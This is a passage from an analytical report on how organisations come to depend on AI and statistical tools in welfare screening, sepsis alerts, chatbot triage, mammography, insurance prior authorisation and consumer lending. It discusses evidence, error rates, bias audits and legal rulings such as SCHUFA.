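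From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find something. The city shelved the model that November.

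Lighthouse Reports attributed part of the poor performance to the threshold, which was probably too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias has no such simple explanation. Outsiders are limited in what they can check, because the city ran the tests itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

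When the city measured the manual process, it also found bias, with women more likely than men to face a needless investigation. The pilot's failure does not show that caseworkers do better. The two could not be compared directly because the model fully replaced manual screening during those three months. An office that runs such a pilot should keep sending a random portion of cases through the old process. Amsterdam did at least set out what the model had to achieve, look at the results and stop. Stopping was presumably much easier after three months than it would have been after three years, when the people who used to do the screening might have moved on.

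### Language models in policy and casework

Governments mostly use language models to draft, summarise and search, and the main benefit claimed is saved time. In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave thousands of civil servants Microsoft's Copilot for three months. It reported in June 2025 that users estimated they saved a little under half an hour a day. That would be nearly a fifteenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, a large saving for an office tool.

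The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot over much the same period. Its users were generally satisfied and found it quicker for some written work, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Both results can be true if people misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken, or if they save ten minutes on a draft and spend them on work that nobody measures. The tools in both trials ran on models that are now long out of date, so today's savings could be considerably larger. To find out, a department would have to count finished work and check its quality, since asking users how much time they saved would leave the same doubt.

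Errors can also enter through work that an office buys. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department, after an outside academic noticed references to publications that did not exist. The original report also included an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model. The department maintained that the report's substance was unaffected, which may be right. But a policy team with no one left who knows the literature would have trouble catching such mistakes.

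Some agencies have introduced AI while losing staff. The US tax service lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025 and began introducing AI agents later that year, so AI had not already taken over the work of the people who left. If the agents do well, taxpayers will be better off than they would have been with the cuts alone. But the agency has also lost people who could have done the work by hand, and it may struggle to tell how much of any later improvement or decline is due to the software.

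### Signs of dependence in a public office

Appeal results are the easiest evidence to obtain and to misread. If an office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 30 of them win, the success rate is 60 per cent, but those who appealed are a small and unusual group. The assessor knows only that at least 30 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and the true number could be as high as 980. To narrow this range, experienced staff should decide a random sample of the unappealed refusals again, without seeing the system's output. If they find 10 mistakes in 100, the 950 unappealed refusals probably contain about 95. It also helps to separate appeals that succeeded on new evidence from those where the file already contained the answer, because the second kind point to a fault in the original decision. The assessor should then check whether the office changed anything for other claimants after it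 lost.

The next measure is the share of decisions with a named decision-maker. A name, like a signature, does not prove that the person considered the case, so the assessor should pick some recent decisions and ask the people named what evidence they looked at and what would have changed their decision. The Dutch reviewers could be named, but they could not have explained the flags. The assessor can also work out how much time officials have for each decision. An official who signs off 200 debts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

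The last sign is whether staff can still decide cases without the system. The assessor can take 50 old files with well-established outcomes, remove the scores and recommendations, and ask caseworkers to decide them. This shows how accurate the caseworkers are, which the assessor can't learn from switching the system off and seeing how much work they get through. Both veterans and people who joined after the system was installed should take the test, since the newer staff may be the only ones left in a few years.

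## Diagnosis, triage and treatment approval in healthcare

Hospitals use AI to decide which patients staff should see first and to help read scans. Health insurers use it in deciding which treatments to pay for. A hospital that overlooks a serious infection may have only hours to correct the mistake, and may never learn that it made one, whereas a benefits office that gets a claim wrong can refund the money a year later.

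### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to catch it early. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies their patient records software. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. If the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and may order blood cultures and antibiotics.

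Three measures describe how well such alerts work. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, the measure that matters to the nurse answering the alert.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, and its model has a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent:

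| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 13 per cent. Staff examine about eight flagged patients for each one who has sepsis, and 47 of the 70 cases trigger no alert. The model classifies 795 of 1,000 patients correctly, fewer than the 930 that software would classify correctly if it never raised an alert.

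The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would produce about 7 true alerts and 167 false ones, and the share of alerts that were correct would fall to 4 per cent. So a supplier can quote a figure that is accurate for one hospital but badly wrong for another.

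The rates in this example come from a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, who tested the first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, on patients at the University of Michigan. Other researchers tested it on patients at their own hospitals, with mixed and often poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

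One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could do well in the developer's tests by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

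| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case arising within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version is clearly better. At the same sensitivity, the old one's positive predictive value at these sites was 7 to 14 per cent. But hospitals differ widely, and one that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. MetroHealth's alerts were right less often than Oregon's, despite higher specificity, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

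The 60 per cent figure also leaves some patients out. During the first hour the model cannot produce a reliable score until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan those people made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. With them included, the alerts there came in time for about 42 per cent of cases.

In the cases it caught, the model typically crossed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture. That could be enough to save lives, but the study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

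The researchers could not make the ideal comparison, running both versions silently with no alerts reaching staff, because the sites "were dependent on these models for clinical care". All four had been using the first version for alerts until then. Hospitals had come to depend on a model that did poorly in several outside tests, so an assessor can't treat dependence as a sign of quality. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

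Without the model, doctors could still recognise and treat sepsis, and nurses could screen patients with simpler scores based on vital signs and blood tests, although the model's new version outperforms several of these. But staff could not keep rechecking every patient. Scoring 400 patients every 15 minutes means 38,400 scores a day. An interruption would be most likely to harm patients whom staff were not already worried about.

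### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Some triage now happens before a patient contacts a hospital. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an AI assistant for health questions. Around 40 million US adults use it each day, according to OpenAI figures cited in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health in February. They presented 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine under 16 conditions each, producing 960 responses. Three doctors had independently judged how urgent each case was. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the emergencies and overestimated it in 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases.

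ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it sometimes advised getting an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and it gave the same advice for a patient who was about to stop breathing properly. Advice probably matters most in these less obvious cases, since somebody whose face has suddenly drooped on one side may already be calling an ambulance. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the product also showed its crisis alerts inconsistently when users described suicidal thoughts.

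Written cases are an imperfect substitute for conversations with real patients, who may mention another symptom when asked, or leave out an important one. OpenAI can also change the underlying model at any time, so these figures describe the product only as it was in early 2026. A fair judgement should also consider how people decide without a chatbot, which may be worse.

A hospital cannot manage this system as it manages its sepsis alerts, because the hospital did not buy the system. The hospital cannot control how cautious the advice is, and it keeps no record of the people who stayed at home after receiving it.

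### Reading mammograms

The strongest evidence for relying on AI in a hospital comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two breast radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

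The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this workflow or to standard reading. Amsterdam's welfare pilot had no such comparison group.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers rather than cancers found at screening, because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. If the AI had sent many cancers to a single radiologist who then missed them, interval cancers should have increased.

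HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, but a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than standard reading, and it did.

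The other results also favour the AI workflow. Earlier analyses of the same trial showed that AI support increased cancer detection at screening by 29 per cent and cut reading work by 44 per cent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). In the final analysis, sensitivity was 73.8 per cent with standard reading and significantly higher with AI-supported reading. Epocrates reports that specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the AI workflow detected more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

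A screening programme would have much better grounds for relying on this workflow than a hospital has for relying on sepsis alerts, because it would know how patients fared over two years compared with similar patients whose mammograms were read by two radiologists. But the evidence comes from one country, and presumably from radiologists who trained without the software. Later radiologists who train with it may be less able to catch what it misses.

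Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, suggests in AJMC that radiologists could use the 44 per cent saving for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and each of its radiologists can do 10,000 readings a year. Reading every mammogram twice takes 200,000 readings, which requires 20 radiologists. With 44 per cent fewer readings, the total falls to 112,000, and 12 radiologists are enough.

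If the other eight radiologists now work in the same hospital's diagnostic clinics, the programme could call them back when the AI becomes unavailable, although patients at those clinics would have to wait. If they retired and the hospital never replaced them, the remaining 12 could give only 60,000 women a double reading. They could instead read all 100,000 mammograms once without AI, but MASAI did not test removing both the software and the second radiologist. The 12 may also have become worse at reading without AI, as a study of colonoscopy suggests can happen.

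A screening programme may have no spare capacity when it adopts AI. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and a programme that needs 20 but can find only 12 might adopt AI for that reason. It would then depend on the system from the first day. That could still be the right decision if the alternative was to screen fewer women, but the programme should not describe the AI as easy to do without.

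### How a prediction can shorten a hospital patient's aftercare

A health insurer's refusal to pay often decides whether a patient gets treated. Many treatments need prior authorisation, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. In the US, Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and private companies provide a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, or about 145,000 a day, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). Some of these insurers contend that AI helps clinicians make decisions and reduces paperwork, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes.

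The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for people who move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the workflow:

1. The tool draws on the records of similar patients to estimate how long this one will stay, how much they will recover and where they are likely to go afterwards.
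2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing the stay.
3. For that review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either extends the cover or refers the case to a doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether to refuse. UnitedHealth says that only doctors can do so, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used an AI tool in place of doctors to make coverage decisions. The judge dismissed most of their claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its own contract documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

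The prediction can affect who faces a refusal even if no doctor sees it, because it can determine when a case is reviewed. Suppose two patients recover at the same pace, but the tool predicts a stay of 15 days for one and 25 for the other. The coordinator reviews the first patient's case on day 14, and the doctor, reading only the medical records, decides that the patient could manage at home. The second patient is in the same condition that day, but nobody reviews his case for another ten days.

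UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and that federal rules require periodic assessments anyway. The strength of this defence depends on how free coordinators were to ignore the tool. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. On a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours, so coordinators had hardly any room for judgement if managers enforced the goal.

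In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises one finding, that UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

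This does not show that the tool caused the increase, because UnitedHealth also brought in a whole company at the same time, naviHealth, with its own staff, training and targets. naviHealth also manages stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If refusals rose just as fast there, the tool would look much less important. The plaintiffs may find this comparison hard to make, because the court ruled that documents about policies at those facilities were irrelevant.

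The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, what savings the company expected, and how it evaluated and paid its coordinators. The order did not cover the source code or the data. An assessor would probably learn more from the pay and evaluation records than from the code or data, because they would show what happened to staff who disagreed with the prediction.

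No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The case had not reached class certification in May 2026, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The two accounts imply very different degrees of dependence. If UnitedHealth is right, it could drop nH Predict and have its roughly 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays choose the review dates themselves. If the plaintiffs are right, the company's 122 doctors would have to do work the tool had been doing, and the insurer might be unable to refuse care at the same rate. As with Robodebt, the organisation could continue its basic task but would lose the savings.

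Critics of these refusals often cite appeals. A letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026) says that, according to a government inspector's report this year, 95 per cent of refused requests for post-hospital care in Medicare Advantage succeeded on appeal. That rate is high, but it covers only the refusals that somebody contested, as do appeal results in a benefits office.

### Medicare's own experiment

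Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to ask permission in advance. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot that requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Under the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), six technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

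The government had a reason to look more closely at this spending. Medicare's average spending per service on skin substitutes for wounds, which are on the list of procedures, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to research by the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

A doctor sends the patient's records to the company, whose software helps check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and the doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. If the doctor treats the patient without requesting approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

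The controversy is mostly about paying the companies a share of the spending they avert. If a procedure costs Medicare $5,000 and the company's share is 10 per cent (a rate invented for this example), a refusal that stands earns the company $500 and an approval earns it nothing. CMS reduces the payment if the company's decisions are slow or inaccurate. But poor scores for quality cut it by only 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave the company at least $450, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group suing CMS for records of the pilot.

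CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the government's reply. A company gets nothing for a refusal that is reversed on resubmission or appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of handling each request. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the pilot. These are real safeguards, but most work only if the doctor or patient persists. If the doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee unless CMS happens to audit that case.

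The pilot started badly. Records that EFF obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In February it told Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter, which covers Arizona, blamed a short lead time and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews.

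Most of this is evidence of a rushed launch and is little help in judging whether the AI assesses requests well. EFF acknowledges that important questions about the systems remain open. The records do suggest that one company depended on its software. About a month before the pilot started, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available". It apparently had no way to review requests by hand, so its fallback was to approve them without review. This was convenient for patients but defeated the purpose of the pilot.

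WISeR has also reduced the amount of care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the other states, visits for epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0 per cent and visits for the other services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the approval requirement, since doctors would probably order fewer injections even if humans reviewed every request without AI.

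In a survey, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when procedures don't go ahead, so they have an interest in the survey's result, but a patient in pain still has to wait. When an approval system stops working, the payer spends no more than before and may spend less, so it has less reason to repair the system quickly than a hospital has to repair its sepsis alerts.

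The government could still abandon WISeR fairly easily. Its regional contractors continue to process Medicare claims, and they are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews instead of receiving a share of the savings. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress did not enact it. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026. Ending the pilot in 2031 could be harder if CMS relies on the savings by then.

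### Errors that nobody complains about

In sepsis care, the worst silent error is missing a patient who has sepsis, triggers no alert and never receives treatment. Wong and colleagues could not count such patients, because their definition of a sepsis case required a culture and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the second version on the same clinical definition, so these patients may have gone into the training data as people without sepsis. The Dutch benefits example had the same flaw, because every unchecked claim counted as correct. To find the missing cases, a hospital would need doctors to read the full charts of a random sample of patients who died or went to intensive care without triggering an alert.

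Bad advice from a chatbot does not appear in hospital records unless somebody asks about it. Emergency staff could routinely ask patients who seek care late whether they had consulted a chatbot and record the advice they received, but this would still miss people who never came to the hospital.

In mammography, a silent error eventually shows up as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings. A programme can trace these errors through a cancer registry if it has kept each woman's risk score and a record of how many radiologists read her images. But this takes up to two years, and the numbers in any one place are small. At the rate in the MASAI trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16 interval cancers. If the software deteriorated and the number rose to 21, the clinic would struggle to distinguish the rise from chance, so programmes need to pool their figures.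 For a faster warning, they can send a random sample of low-risk mammograms to a second radiologist who does not know the risk score.

When an insurer wrongly refuses care, the patient may go home and get worse without appealing. As in a benefits office, unappealed refusals could be rechecked blind, here by independent clinicians, and the insurer can check how many of those patients soon returned to hospital. For a tool like nH Predict, the most useful record would show both the predicted discharge date and the date cover ended. If cover keeps ending on the predicted day for patients who recovered at very different speeds, the prediction is determining when cover ends, whoever signed the refusal. Wrongful approvals are even less likely to produce a complaint, because the patient gets the treatment and the doctor gets the money. To find them, CMS would have to review a sample of approved requests,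 and it could sensibly start with those Innovaccer approved while its software was unfinished.

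## Credit decisions by lenders

Lenders used statistical scores decades before hospitals or benefits offices did. In consumer credit, the score now often determines the decision, and sometimes nobody at the lender looks at the application.

### From application to answer

Someone applying online for a $10,000 loan fills in a form about their income, work, housing costs and debts, and the lender may also ask to see recent bank transactions. The lender then buys the applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The bureau usually also supplies a score, which summarises how people with similar records have repaid.

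The lender's own model uses this information to estimate the probability of default. The older kind of model is a scorecard, which gives a fixed number of points for each answer and adds them up. Eight months in a job earns the same points whatever else is on the form. Many lenders have moved to gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can give a new job little weight for most applicants but count it against someone whose credit cards are nearly full. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, gradient boosting made up 32 per cent of AI use cases across UK finance, compared with 10 per cent for the next most common type.

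The lender then sets a threshold for refusing loans. If it earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on one that defaults, it breaks even at a default probability of 10 per cent, because nine gains of $600 cancel one loss. It might refuse everyone whose default probability is higher than that.

Applicants below it get a price. The lender studied by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, bases its price on the share of the loan that it expects never to recover:

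expected loss = sum over all months of (chance of default that month × (principal still owed − amount recovered)) / original loan

If our applicant has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting when $8,000 is outstanding and a 3 per cent chance when $4,000 is outstanding, and the lender would recover nothing, the expected loss is ($320 + $120) / $10,000, or 4.4 per cent. The interest rate has to cover that loss, the lender's costs and a target profit, which this lender sets higher for riskier loans. Software decides whether to approve the loan and what rate to charge, with no human intervention.

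Language models are more likely to help prepare the inputs to a credit decision than to make the decision. They can read payslips, sort bank transactions into wages and rent, or draft the summary that a loan officer reads. But a mistake in these inputs can change the decision. If a language model counts a gift from the applicant's parents as salary, the credit model will produce a wrong probability even though it is working as designed.

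### Reasons and appeals

US law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days to respond. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars the lender from simply saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by subtraction. One method in the regulation's official commentary compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 130:

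| Item | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances close to the limit | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| One missed payment last year | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Eight months at current address | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Income | 45 | 42 | None |
| Total | 90 | 135 | |

The letter would cite the card balances first and the missed payment second.

In a boosted model, the effect of one input depends on the others, so subtraction does not work. Many firms instead use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 4 per cent chance of default. A new job alone raises this to 5 per cent and high card balances alone raise it to 7 per cent, but the two together raise it to 14 per cent. The new job adds 1 percentage point if we count it first and 7 if we count it second,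 so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The same method gives the balances a value of 6, and the two values add up to the full increase of 10.

The letter would then list card balances first. This is accurate but may not help the applicant much, since they can't tell from it that the problem is the combination, or that settling into the job would be enough to bring them below a 10 per cent threshold. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 64 per cent of firms using AI used Shapley values and 72 per cent ranked inputs by importance. But 46 per cent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood their systems, largely because outside suppliers had built them.

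A language model can write a fluent explanation for any credit refusal, but the factors it mentions may not be the ones that affected its output. The lender can check by changing each factor in the file and running the case again.

Appeals work best when the data are wrong. A refused applicant in the US can get a free copy of their credit bureau file, dispute an entry and ask the lender to reconsider. Applicants whose data are right will find it much harder to argue that the model is wrong, because the lender never sees whether people it refused would have repaid. Lenders also do not generally have to give reasons to people who accept a worse offer. These borrowers may receive a notice that their credit record affected the terms, but it need not explain the lender's calculation.

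### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender may be unable to explain a score it bought. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

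EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when choosing whether to offer a contract. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bureau would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the bureau calculated the score.

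A bureau in this position needs one of three legal grounds: a contract that requires the automated decision, a law that permits it, or the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people put their case to a human being and contest the result. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract in Austria, the Court added that people must get an understandable account of how the procedure used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU's AI Act will set further requirements for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but these have been delayed.

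Under the SCHUFA test, a credit bureau's obligations depend partly on how much lenders rely on its score in practice. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that treats it as final, but only as information at a bank that reads the whole file. The bureau may not know how a given bank uses the score. An assessor could find out by comparing applicants with similar files but different scores and checking how often the outcome followed the score.

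### Who gains and who loses

Better prediction helps some borrowers and hurts others, even when nobody intends it. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared how traditional statistical models and machine learning would treat different groups when used to predict defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning.

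A machine learning model could widen racial disparities in lending in two ways. It might infer a borrower's race from other details, or it might fit the true pattern of risk more closely than a simpler model does. For example, if defaults rise steeply only below an income of $30,000, a straight-line model will understate the risk of the poorest borrowers. A flexible model will correct this, which hurts any group with a larger share of people below that income. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to flexibility. If they are right, removing inputs that stand in for race would leave most of the effect in place. But they simulated the market and did not observe lenders switching models.

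Lenders' actual prices are harder to judge, because outsiders rarely see everything the lender knew about risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing mortgages that carry the same credit risk for the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many US mortgages against default. They charge lenders a fee from a grid that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore faces the same credit risk on every loan within one cell of the grid, so any difference in interest rates must come from something else.

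In that working paper, Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home, or $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. Among fintechs, which take applications online and price them by algorithm, the gap was 5.3 basis points. Across home purchases and refinancing, fintechs discriminated about 40 per cent less, according to the paper.

The journal version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), weakened that conclusion. It found similar disparities at fintechs and other lenders for mortgages guaranteed by the two companies. Fintechs had smaller disparities only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The journal version also lowered the estimated annual cost to minority borrowers from $765 million to over $450 million. The data mostly cover 2009 to 2015, so they are poor evidence about today's models, but they show that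 automating an application does not necessarily remove a price gap. One explanation in the working paper is that lenders charge more where borrowers shop around less, which software can do without any information on race.

Coots and colleagues reached a rather different result for 79,251 personal loans that one US fintech platform made in 2019. They had the monthly repayments and every input to the platform's model, and they compared profits across groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans should be about equally profitable for each group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid less than their default rates justified, and women had paid more.

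The likely cause was miscalibration, meaning that a group's predicted default rates differed from the actual rates. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. The researchers also tested whether the lender wanted lower profits on some groups and whether some groups shopped around more, but neither explained the gaps.

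Giving the model each applicant's race and gender would correct the errors, but it would also cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise their average rates by 0.8 points. US law forbids using race or gender in the decision, so this lender could not legally make the correction. Both studies rely on a separate rule against disparate impact, which bars lenders from using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group unless creditworthiness justifies it. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give enforcement of such rules low priority.

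These findings are compatible. With a guaranteed mortgage, someone other than the lender bears the risk of default, so a price gap within the grid reflects what the lender thought it could charge. The personal loan platform misjudged the risk itself. The profit test can also miss serious discrimination, because it covers only people who got loans. A lender that refused half its creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the rest correctly would pass.

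### Asking a language model to assess a loan

Researchers have also tested language models as loan officers. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), one of the older audits, asked five models to set a mortgage applicant's interest rate, using prompts that stated whether the applicant was white or Black. When the prompt contained little else about the applicant, three of the models produced a racial gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points that an earlier study had found in real mortgages. But the models included Llama 3.1, from 2024, and a lender has no good reason to put an applicant's race in a prompt.

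Names are a more realistic test, because they appear on every application. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but typically Black or white names. The models' decisions were fair, but bias remained inside the models. The remaining bias might matter if a lender later changes the prompt or retrains the model, since a test of the old decisions would not cover the new ones.

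The largest of these audits found no statistically significant differences when only the applicant's name changed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons in advance and corrected for the one or two that would normally look significant by chance. Their method did detect artificial disparities of known size that they planted to test it.

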